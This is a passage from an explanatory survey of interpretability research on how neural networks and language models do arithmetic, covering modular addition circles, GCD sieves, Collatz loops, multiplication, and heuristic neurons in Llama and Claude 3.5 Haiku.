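Frequency 1 alone gives the right answer the highest score, but only by 0.16, so a small error inside the network could put a wrong answer ahead. Adding the second frequency increases the margin to 1.30, because wrong answers that score high on one circle score low on the other.

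The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On frequency 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, since 14 × 8 = 112 is almost exactly one full turn of 113. On frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. An answer off by 16 scores close to 1 on both of these frequencies, but below zero on frequency 52.

The formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. When the researchers removed the five frequencies, the network did worse than guessing. When they removed everything except those frequencies, its loss fell by 70 per cent, so the parts the formula leaves out were mostly noise. Four more networks trained from different random weights used the same method, each with its own set of three or four frequencies.

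This is an algorithm even in the strict sense, because it gives the right answer for every input of the task. Like the column machine, it has small lookup tables, which store the positions of 113 numbers, and it reuses them in all 12,769 sums. The method would work for any p, but this network's weights only contain positions for p = 113, so it would have to learn new ones to add modulo 127.

### What happens before the jump

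Once the researchers knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could track them through training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network didn't use these frequencies and only memorized answers. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it relied on them increasingly, even for sums it had memorized, but it still did poorly on unseen sums, apparently because the memorized answers interfered. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the memorized answers faded and accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply. The general method had therefore been developing gradually for thousands of passes before that accuracy improved.

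The researchers attribute the change to *weight decay*, a training setting that keeps shrinking the weights and so favours solutions with small weights. The trigonometric method needs smaller weights than memorizing thousands of sums does. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also describes grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives the simpler explanation that, once the training loss is low enough, the network can reduce it further only by learning the right features.

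In experiments by Nanda and colleagues, networks never generalized without weight decay or some other form of *regularization*, techniques that discourage needlessly complicated solutions. With enough training sums, the delay disappeared, and performance on seen and unseen sums improved together.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the trigonometric method the Clock and found that some networks appeared to use a different one. They trained networks on addition modulo 59. In one design, they fixed the attention to give both inputs equal weight. Attention of this kind can only average the inputs' positions, which gives the point halfway between them, and can't multiply the inputs together.

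The midpoint turns out to be nearly enough. On a clock face, the point halfway between 2 and 4 lies on the line from the centre to 3, and so does the point halfway between 1 and 5. The point halfway between 8 and 10 lies on the same line, extended to 9. All three pairs add up to 6 modulo 12. Every answer has its own line through the centre, and the lines divide the disc into slices, like a pizza. To find the slice, the network needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ordinary neurons. The score for candidate c is

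|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. The first factor creates a weakness because two numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the centre, whatever their sum. On a clock face, this is true of 1 and 7, which add up to 8, and of 2 and 8, which add up to 10. With 59 numbers on the circle, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close.

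Pairs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another, so extra circles help with this weakness. When the researchers left the equal-attention network with a single circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 91.4 per cent with three circles. A network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three. On each isolated circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the equal-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent.

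Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention part-way between the two designs. As the design got closer to ordinary attention, the algorithm the networks learned changed fairly abruptly from the Pizza to the Clock. In wider networks, the change happened closer to ordinary attention.

Many other networks fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 per cent of the deeper ones, had number codes that met the researchers' test for a circle. The test was strict, so some of the rest may have used imperfect circles. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not work out how those networks add.

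### Is there one algorithm behind them?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of the same abstract procedure. In their account, the procedure is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which allows a large remainder problem to be split into small ones. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A network could add modulo 91 by finding the sum's remainders for 7 and 13 separately and then choosing the answer that fits both, much as the estimating machine combines a rough size with a last digit.

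The theorem requires a modulus with suitable factors, and 59 and 113 are prime, but a circle can still give an approximate remainder. In addition modulo 66, the circle of frequency 11 has a period of exactly 6, so a neuron that follows it responds to the remainder after division by 6. Modulo 67, the same frequency has a period of about 6.09, so the neuron responds most strongly to 0, slightly less to 6, less still to 12, and so on. McCracken and colleagues call such a group of numbers an *approximate coset*. Each frequency rules out many candidate answers, and several frequencies together rule out all but one.

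This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose the network picks m frequencies at random for addition modulo n. McCracken and colleagues prove that the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm, with a probability of at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough for a modulus of n = 113, and eight are enough for a modulus a hundred times larger. In the trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow with the logarithm of the modulus. Replacing the first-layer neurons with simple waves usually didn't reduce accuracy, in tests on many networks from one to four layers deep. When the modulus was 66, every network design favoured frequencies that gave exact remainders, as expected if the networks were approximating the theorem.

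MLPs with a single hidden layer and no trainable number codes don't fit the prediction. They learn every available frequency, and the number of frequencies is about half the modulus. Adding a layer or trainable codes reduces that number to a handful, and the researchers don't know why.

Several of the same researchers wrote a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They examined the inputs to the MLP neurons in a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both, the inputs for a single frequency formed the same flat disc of midpoints. They conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues defined it, "does not occur naturally in practice". The dispute is about whether, in the middle of the calculation, attention multiplies the inputs or only adds them and leaves the rest to the MLP. Both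 sides can accept the trigonometric formula for the final scores. But a shared disc doesn't by itself explain why Zhong and colleagues found that the scores depended heavily on the distance between a and b in one design and much less in the other.

The accounts also explain different things. The trigonometric formula predicts what happens to a network when researchers remove particular frequencies. The Pizza predicts which pairs a network with too few circles will get wrong, and shows how a network can add without multiplying. The approximate remainder theorem explains why a few frequencies are enough and why networks of different designs have so much in common, but it doesn't specify how any particular network computes its waves. It therefore resembles the less detailed hypotheses about GPT-2 small, which fitted well because they left out the intermediate steps.

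The same circles may also work for multiplication. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) extends the analysis to multiplication modulo a prime, where adding exponents can replace multiplying. Modulo 11, for example, 8 is 2³ and 5 is 2⁴, so 8 × 5 is 2⁷, or 7. A network that arranges the numbers by exponent can therefore multiply by adding angles. Furuta and colleagues (2024) reported that networks trained on multiplication seemed to use all frequencies, with no clear pattern. But a wave that is regular when the numbers are ordered by exponent looks irregular when they are in their usual order, so a researcher who checks only the latter could easily miss a simple mechanism.

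Results from small networks may not carry over to language models. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B represents the months on a circle but works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 in base 10, then converting 14 to February.

### A list of divisors instead of Euclid's algorithm

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers is the largest number that divides both. Euclid's algorithm finds it for any pair by dividing the larger number by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and so on until the remainder is zero. For 160 and 120, the first remainder is 40, and 40 divides 120 exactly, so the GCD is 40. Some pairs take many more steps.

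In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained four-layer transformers on random pairs of numbers up to a million, written as digits in various bases. The training pairs were always new, so the networks had little opportunity to memorize. In base 10, the best network got 84.7 per cent of random pairs right. When Charton tested every GCD from 1 to 100 equally often, the same network got only 13 right (1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100), which suggests that its errors on random pairs were not just occasional slips in a sound method.

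When the GCD was not on its list, the network answered with the largest number on the list that divides the GCD. It gave 5 for pairs whose GCD is 15, 4 for 36, and 1 for 7. This rule predicted its answer for about 99.9 per cent of pairs.

The network's accuracy was high because most pairs in the test set had a small GCD. Two random numbers have a GCD of k with probability 6/(π²k²), so a network that always answered 1 would score 61 per cent. The 13 values on the list cover 84 per cent of random pairs, which is almost exactly the network's score.

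| Base | Prime factors of the base | Accuracy on random pairs | GCDs from 1 to 100 learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 81.6% | 7 |
| 10 | 2, 5 | 84.7% | 13 |
| 11 | 11 | 61.8% | 2 |
| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 94.7% | 27 |
| 420 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 96.8% | 38 |

The base matters because the last few digits of a number show whether the base's factors divide it. In base 10, multiples of 25 end in 00, 25, 50 or 75, while a multiple of 3 can end in any digit.

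With very large bases, networks sometimes learned other primes after a long delay. In base 1,000, one network had learned 13 GCDs after 84 rounds of 300,000 examples, then made no visible progress for about 100 rounds. Its accuracy on pairs with a GCD of 3 rose from 0.2 per cent in round 188 to 93 per cent by round 193, and it then learned GCDs that are multiples of 3. Charton compares this to grokking, though the network had not memorized its training data first.

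Changing the mix of training examples helped much more. When numbers are drawn evenly up to a million, 90 per cent are above 100,000, and easy pairs such as 6 and 9 almost never appear. Charton changed the sampling so that one-digit numbers were as common as six-digit ones. In base 10, the network then learned 48 GCDs instead of 13. When he also made large GCDs more common, it learned 65. The best networks in larger bases learned 91, missing only the nine primes from 59 to 97.

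When all GCDs were equally common in training, the base-10 network still sorted pairs into the same groups, but its answer for each group kept changing. At one point it answered 1 for every pair whose GCD was 1, 3, 7, 9 and so on. Two rounds later it answered 73 for all of them. Its accuracy on random pairs fell from 81 per cent to 4 per cent. With the usual mix of GCDs, the smallest in each group is by far the most common, so the network learns to give that one as its answer.

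Charton calls the method a sieve because the network splits its groups further with each new prime it learns. The method is unrelated to Euclid's algorithm. It is also not a complete algorithm, because the network has to learn each prime separately and there are infinitely many primes.

### The right calculation with the wrong number of steps

In the Collatz sequence, an even number n is followed by n/2 and an odd number by (3n + 1)/2. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained networks to carry out many of these steps at once. The network is given an odd number and must apply the odd rule until the result is even, then halve it until it is odd again. Starting from 7, three steps of the odd rule give 11, 17 and 26, and one halving gives the answer, 13. The calculation has two loops, whose lengths vary with the starting number.

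The researchers trained 56 transformers, one for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million random odd numbers up to a trillion. Accuracy was 99.7 per cent in bases 16, 24 and 32, but 37 per cent in base 11 and 25 per cent in base 3. In every base, accuracy jumped between the same few levels during training.

The levels have a simple explanation. The last binary digits of a number determine how long both loops are, and the networks learned one ending at a time, always in about the same order:

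| Binary ending | Steps in the two loops | Share of odd numbers | Total so far | A base that stopped here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1 and 1 | 25% | 25% | 3 |
| 1011 | 2 and 1 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 11 |
| 1101 | 1 and 2 | 12.5% | 50% | |
| 00111 | 3 and 1 | 6.25% | 56.25% | 13 |

The base-11 network got at least 96 per cent of numbers right when their binary form had one of two endings, and less than 1 per cent of all others. Networks do better with even bases because a number's last digits in an even base reveal something about its binary ending. In base 3, by contrast, a number ending in 0, 1 or 2 can be odd or even.

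In more than 90 per cent of errors, a network did the right arithmetic but ran the loops for the wrong number of steps. It usually used the longest loops it had learned. Children with a subtraction bug make a similar error.

Charton and Narayanan conclude that the networks learn deep properties of the problem and don't rely on shortcuts. The evidence partly supports this, because each ending covers billions of numbers, nearly all of them absent from the training data. But a real loop would repeat until the number changed from odd to even, and would work for any ending. These networks instead learn one ending after another, and a long enough list of endings would produce 99.7 per cent accuracy.

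### The middle digits of a product

Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes a fixed number of steps but is still difficult to learn from answers alone. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 products, with the digits reversed so that it wrote the units first. It got about 1 per cent of answers right but 81 per cent of digits. If the errors had been spread randomly over the eight digits, about 19 per cent of answers would have been right.

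The errors were in the middle. Let a₀ and b₀ be the units digits of the two numbers, a₁ and b₁ the tens digits, and so on. The total for position k is

tₖ = (sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + (carry from position k − 1).

The last digit of tₖ goes into the answer, and the rest is carried. For 8,331 × 5,015 = 41,779,965, the calculation goes like this:

| Position | Products to add | Total with carry | Digit written | Learned in standard training? |
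|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (units) | 1 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 6 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 19 | 9 | Yes, but later |
| 3 | 4 | 49 | 9 | No |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 7 | No |
| 5 | 2 | 17 | 7 | No |
| 6 | 1 | 41 | 1 | No |
| 7 | carry only | 4 | 4 | Yes |

Position 3 has only four products, but the carry into it depends on six others. The network never learned to combine all these products, and it stopped improving after it learned the easy digits. A 12-layer network failed in the same way.

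Two changes to the training solved the problem. In the first, each example initially included the written steps of the calculation, and the researchers removed a few more steps in every round until only the question and answer were left. The network could then multiply without writing anything out, and it got all 1,000 test problems right. Those problems are a small sample of the about 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so the network could still have an error rate of perhaps up to 0.3 per cent.

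The first layer's attention in this network selects pairs of digits and stores information about their products at earlier positions in the text. The second layer then retrieves the products needed for each digit of the answer. A probe recovered the running total tₖ much more accurately from the successful network than from the failed one. The successful network also represented digits with Fourier features, including those of periods 2 and 5, which together place the ten digits at the corners of a pentagonal prism.

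The second change used no written steps. The researchers also trained the network to predict each tₖ from its internal state, and accuracy on whole answers rose to 99 per cent. This is good evidence that the network had lacked the running total. But Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the fix is specific to multiplication. It depends on knowing in advance which intermediate quantity matters.

The title of their paper is a little too strong, because they cite earlier work in which a language model with two billion weights reached 95 per cent accuracy in multiplication after ordinary further training. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) also disputes the diagnosis, arguing that the distant connections arise only because the numbers are written in a single line. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step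 depends only on neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 weights is enough. But the designers supplied the layout and the repeated local step, which are a large part of the algorithm.

### What favours a complete algorithm?

Larger networks were barely more accurate. For GCDs in base 30, a network with fewer than 300,000 weights scored 93.3 per cent and one with 714 million scored 93.4 per cent. The task mattered more than the network's size. Modular addition takes the same few steps for every pair of numbers, so a network with a fixed number of layers can learn the whole procedure. Euclid's algorithm and the Collatz loops take more steps for some inputs than for others, and on both tasks the networks learned a growing set of separate cases.

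Regularization mattered in modular addition because the training set was small enough to memorize. It is unlikely to have the same effect on the GCD and Collatz tasks, where the networks hardly ever saw the same example twice. A better number base and a better mix of training examples improved accuracy on those tasks, sometimes dramatically, but mostly by increasing the number of cases the networks could handle.

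Supervising the intermediate steps changed the procedure the network learned. In multiplication, the accuracy of the same two-layer design rose from 1 per cent to 99 or 100 per cent when training supervised the running totals. Such training is closer to how children learn column arithmetic than to discovering an algorithm from examples.

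## How do language models add in a single pass?

A language model that answers a sum immediately must do the whole calculation in a single forward pass. Nikankin and colleagues examined that pass in four models: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

Their problems had two numbers from 0 to 300, one of the four basic operators and an equals sign, as in "226 − 68 =". Each number and answer was a single token, so the model had to produce 158 in one step. Llama-3-8B got 97 per cent of the additions right, 96 per cent of the subtractions, 84 per cent of the multiplications and 92 per cent of the whole-number divisions. The researchers used only problems the model solved to look for its mechanism.

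### From the numbers to the equals sign

To find the parts that matter, the researchers used activation patching, with problems such as "21 + 17 =" as the source of the swapped states. Let r be the original answer (158), r′ the other problem's answer (38), P a probability before the swap and P* the same probability after it. The component's effect is

E = ½ [(P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r)].

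Suppose a swap raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4. The two terms are 2 and 1, and the effect is 1.5.

Each layer of Llama-3-8B has 32 attention *heads*, and each head moves its own information between positions. Very few heads mattered for arithmetic, and three were important for all four operators. One copies the first number to the position of the equals sign, another copies the second number, and the third copies the operator. Performance did not suffer when the researchers stopped earlier heads from adding anything to the copied positions, so each of the three heads carries information about only one token.

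By then, the model's first MLP has encoded properties of the numbers. One of its neurons responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and another to numbers that end in 8.

Probes could read the answer reliably only at the last position, from layer 16 of 32 onwards. Since the only important parts in those later layers are MLPs, the MLPs presumably produce the answer there. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, also found that attention brings in the numbers and MLPs combine them in GPT-NeoX-20B. The right answer appeared from about layer 26 of 44 for small sums, but only around layers 35 to 40 for larger ones. GPT-2 XL, which can hardly add, showed no such separation of roles. GPT-NeoX-20B solved at most 12 per cent of problems with three numbers, such as 75 + 16 − 48.

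### How much does the circuit explain?

Nikankin and colleagues measured how well their circuit accounts for the model's behaviour with a score called *faithfulness*:

F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅)).

NL is the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any token. NL(M) is its value for the whole model, which is always 1 here because the model solves all the problems. To measure NL(c), the researchers set every component outside the circuit to its average over many problems, and to measure NL(∅), they do this for every component.

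The circuit scored 0.96 on average. It contained all the MLP layers but only six attention heads for addition, subtraction or division. Multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 0.90.

Faithfulness measures how close the circuit brings the right answer's logit to the highest logit, so a score of 0.96 doesn't mean that the circuit gets 96 per cent of problems right. If NL(∅) is 0.4 and NL(c) is 0.976, faithfulness is 0.576 / 0.6 = 0.96, but the circuit's answer is wrong because another token has a slightly higher logit.

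### What the neurons respond to

Repeating the swaps on single neurons showed that about 200 per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for high faithfulness. That is about 3,200 neurons per operator across 16 layers. Roughly 45 per cent of each operator's important neurons were unique to it.

The researchers then plotted each neuron's response to every pair of numbers, and checked which number tokens its output made more likely. Many neurons had patterns that a person can describe:

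| Type of heuristic | The neuron responds when | Answers it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Range | the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180 | numbers in that range |
| Remainder | the result of a subtraction is a multiple of 8 | 192, 384, 288 and others |
| Digit pattern | a sum has 6 as its tens digit | 164, 163, 464 and others |
| Identical numbers | the two numbers are equal | 0, in subtraction |
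| Several results | a quotient is one of two to four particular numbers | those numbers |

Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, for instance by activating when the first is below 50. Their output often doesn't directly promote a sensible answer, and seems to supply information to later layers.

A few rules together can pick out 158, even though no single rule can. In the simplified example below, each rule adds one point to every answer it matches. The range from 150 to 180 comes from the study, and the other rules are invented examples of the types it reports.

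| Rule for 226 − 68 | 157 | 158 | 168 | 178 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Between 140 and 170 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ends in 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves 2 when divided by 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | **4** | 3 | 3 |

In the real model, hundreds of neurons add different amounts to the scores of possible answers, and the model outputs the answer with the highest total. The mechanism is called a "bag" because the contributions add up in no particular order.

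An automatic procedure matched neurons to heuristics. For a heuristic that covered 1,000 problems, for example, it took the 1,000 problems on which a neuron responded most strongly. For heuristics about the result, it also factored in how much the neuron promoted the right answer. If the heuristic covered at least 600 of those 1,000 problems, the procedure assigned it to the neuron. By this test, 91 per cent of the 3,200 top neurons for each operator matched at least one heuristic.

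The labels are better evidence for narrow rules than for broad ones. A neuron that responded at random would score about 0.5 on "the first number is even", because half of all problems fit, so a threshold of 0.6 is only slightly above chance. The same neuron would score only about 0.05 on a rule that covers one problem in twenty. The case for the heuristics therefore depends heavily on what happens when researchers remove the neurons.

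### Switching the heuristics off

In one ablation experiment, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one heuristic at a time. They then tested the model on 100 problems that the heuristic covered and 100 that it didn't. Accuracy on the covered problems fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. Accuracy on the others usually fell less.

When a heuristic was removed, the model therefore still solved most of the problems it covered. The researchers say this is because some neurons don't respond to many of the problems they should, and because other heuristics still support the right answer.

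In the other experiment, the researchers listed the heuristics that should apply to each problem and switched off the neurons that best matched them. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply. So they could predict which neurons a problem depended on from its numbers and answer alone. This is the study's best evidence that the labels describe something the model uses.

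The researchers also expected the model to fail on problems with too few matching heuristics. But when they compared 50 problems that Llama-3-8B solved with 50 that it got wrong, the failed problems had more matching neurons on average. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly lower on those problems, so the researchers attribute the failures to neurons that respond too little or promote the right answer too weakly. This can only be part of the explanation, because a model gives a wrong answer when some other number scores higher than the right one, and the comparison left out the support for wrong answers.

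### How the bag forms during training

A bag of heuristics could have replaced an earlier method late in training, as the trigonometric method replaced memorized sums in small networks. To check, Nikankin and colleagues analysed saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000 to the final step, 143,000.

The final heuristic neurons appeared gradually over that period. At each earlier stage, the neurons that kept their roles to the end accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the heuristics' contribution. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every stage. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that a separate algorithmic mechanism is unlikely.

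The analysis begins about a sixth of the way through training because earlier copies of the model did arithmetic badly. The model could therefore have formed a table of memorized sums and lost it before then. Even fully trained, Pythia gets only 30 per cent of the additions and 4 per cent of the subtractions right. It gets 75 per cent of the divisions right, but half of the division problems have the answer 0. The way its arithmetic developed may therefore not be typical of models that add well.

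### Categories chosen by people, numbers in one token

Nikankin and colleagues point out that they chose the categories themselves, by looking for patterns people can recognize. The neurons that fitted no category had patterns that nobody could clearly describe, but those patterns may be heuristics too. A different set of categories might describe the labelled neurons better.

Sasaki and colleagues, who studied comparisons such as 110 cm versus 1.2 m, avoided part of this problem by defining their heuristics from the task before looking inside a model. They could then test the heuristics against the correct rule on equal terms. But inspecting neurons can reveal rules that nobody thought to test.

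All four models read and write several digits as one token, and Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model with one digit per token might work differently.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, tested this with small four-layer transformers trained to add three-digit numbers. They varied separately how the network read the numbers and how it wrote the answer. Networks that wrote digits started with the units, so that each digit needed only the columns already dealt with. The accuracies below are averages over the five best saved versions of each network:

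| Numbers read as | Answer written as | Accuracy | Digits a probe could find at the equals sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100% | Units only |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% | Units only |
| Digits | Whole number | 98.9% | All three |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 85.3% | All three |

The output format alone determined what the network computed before writing anything. A network that writes one digit at a time can leave the tens and hundreds for later passes, while one that writes whole numbers has to compute the full answer in a single pass. The effect on accuracy is less clear, because reading the inputs as digits greatly helped the networks that wrote whole numbers. Still, the result suggests that Llama-3-8B may use many parallel rules partly because it has to produce a three-digit answer in one step.

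Large models don't follow this pattern exactly. Juan and colleagues found that Gemma4-12B computes at least part of the second digit before writing the first.

There is also some evidence that models that split numbers into tokens differently have similar parts. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds in Llama-3-8B, although it reads 347 as one token. In their example, the researchers take the activity of the units neurons during 261 + 512 = 773 and insert it while the model solves 347 + 231 = 578. Only the last digit of the answer changes, giving 573. Such swaps produced exactly the intended answer 51 per cent of the time for units, 33 per cent for tens and 68.5 per cent for hundreds. Gemma 2 9B, which reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, had similar groups.

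The main experiments included no problems with a carry, where the columns affect one another. The groups were also large, covering about 60 per cent of the neurons in each layer on average. Baeumel and colleagues take their result as evidence of more structure than a loose collection of rules would have. Other researchers go further and argue that the neurons form an algorithm.

### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

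Researchers at Anthropic used a different method to study addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs. The substitute is made of millions of units called *features*, which are usually easier to interpret than neurons. The researchers then traced which features influenced which others as the model computed 36 + 59.

The estimating machine, with its rough and exact paths, is based on this model. When the model adds 36 and 59, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 contribute to the rough path's estimate of about 92, and features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 contribute to the exact path's result, a last digit of 5.

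Each path passes through what the researchers call *lookup table features*, which respond to particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The model needs this step because no single unit can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Suppose a unit adds an input from the first number to an input from the second, and responds if the total is above zero. If it responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because those two combinations use the same four inputs and so their totals can't both be zero or less. The model therefore has to detect combinations like 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 separately, then combine the results in a later layer.

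The researchers tested the two paths by reversing the activity of particular features. Reversing the feature for "ends in 6" weakened the exact path and left the rough path mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. The paths are largely separate, as the tracing suggested, but the model's exact answer after such a change is hard to predict.

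The rules agree well with those Nikankin and colleagues found, although the two studies used different methods and models. In both, ranges and last digits narrow down the answer, and hardly any part of the model represents the complete answer until the late layers. The tracing also shows the order of the steps, from the numbers through the lookup features to the properties of the sum, which the description "bag of heuristics" leaves out.

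The same features also work in text that contains no written sums, where a table of memorized problems of the form "36 + 59 =" would not help. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is active in an astronomical table where an observation starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes, just before the model predicts that it ends at minute 45. It is also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

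The model can also use a sum without writing it down. When it completes "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote 9 as an answer, but features that recognize a longer expression lead it to use the 9 as an intermediate step and write 27.

When asked how it added, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, but that method did not appear in the tracing. The researchers also traced its answer in the conversation where it gave that explanation and found the same features as before, so it had not switched methods.

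Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of the observed patterns may come from the tools rather than the model.

### The same neurons in symbols, code and words

Language models often solve a problem in one form and fail when it appears in another. On one set of multiplication problems, Llama-3-8B got 75 per cent right in symbols, 97 per cent in Python code and 65 per cent as word problems. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* whether the model uses different neurons for each form or the same neurons with varying success.

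In each of three Llama-3 models, researchers ranked the most important neurons separately for each format and kept those that appeared on all three lists. The lists shared the largest proportion of their neurons when each contained about 50 to 100 neurons per layer. For addition and subtraction, the shared neurons were enough to restore nearly full faithfulness when the researchers set all other neurons in the later MLPs to their averages and left attention and the earlier layers intact. Switching off only the shared neurons quickly damaged the model's arithmetic, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect.

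The researchers then took problems that the model solved in code or words but failed in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one:

| Operator | Failures repaired |
|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | more than 97% |
| Multiplication | 80–85% |
| Division | about 90% from word problems, less consistent from code |

Copying random neurons repaired almost nothing. Naganna and colleagues conclude that most such failures come from different activity in a shared circuit rather than from different circuits.

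These repairs are less surprising than they look because the copied neurons promote particular answers, so copying their activity from a run that produced 158 brings over much of the support for 158. The experiment shows that the neurons' output means the same thing in each format, but it doesn't show why their activity was wrong in the failed run. The cause could lie earlier, for example in attention heads that fail to deliver the right numbers to the last position. The researchers did not test whether the formats share those heads.

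They also labelled the shared neurons using Nikankin and colleagues' categories and 0.6 threshold. In Llama-3-8B, 54 per cent of the labelled addition neurons had exactly the same heuristic types in all three formats, compared with about 5 per cent if the labels had been shuffled. For the other operators, the figure was only 20 to 25 per cent. An exact match is a strict test because one neuron can have several labels. When any two formats were compared, an average of 75 per cent of the labels a neuron had in either format appeared in both.

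The shared neurons make it unlikely that the neurons found in the original study respond only to bare strings such as "226 − 68 =". They are also consistent with the reuse of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But all three models tested belong to one family, and every answer was a single token below 1,000. The sharing isn't evidence for or against the claim that the parts are only heuristics, because a complete algorithm would also use the same parts for symbols, code and words.

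## Is a bag of heuristics really an algorithm in disguise?

A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 2 looks like a heuristic on its own, but it could be part of a code that represents each number by a set of remainders, just as the final digit of 22 is part of the numeral. If a language model's neurons together form such a code, and the model adds by applying a fixed rule to it, "bag of heuristics" is a misleading name for them.

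Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, make this case for GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, nearly the same models that Nikankin and colleagues studied. They conclude that all three use the Clock method, which adds two numbers by adding angles.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested language models on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama-3.1-8B got 98.0 per cent right, GPT-J 80.5 per cent and Pythia 77.2 per cent. Pythia scored only 30 per cent in the earlier study, which used larger numbers and gave the equations without instructions.

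A helix is a curve that goes round in circles while moving steadily in one direction, like a coiled spring. In a *generalized helix*, several circles share one line. Kantamneni and Tegmark approximate a model's internal state for the number a as

h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)].

The list in brackets places the number a on a line and on circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. When a is 47, the list is 47, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, −0.98 and 0.19. C is a table of weights, fitted to the model, that turns these nine numbers into the thousands that make up the state.

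A good fit doesn't prove that the model uses the helix, so the researchers tested it with activation patching. Suppose GPT-J is computing 12 + 5, and they replace its state at the 12 with the helix's approximation of 47. If the helix captures what the model uses, the logit of 52 should rise. For comparison, they also inserted the model's real state for 47 and three other approximations: the helix's circles without its line, a polynomial, and one from principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that keeps the directions along which the states vary most. The helix, polynomial and PCA approximations each used nine numbers.

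The table shows how much the right answer's logit rose in GPT-J, on average, at the layer where each method did best:

| Task | Real state | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | **7.21** | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | **7.05** | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | **5.24** | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | **6.65** | 4.84 |
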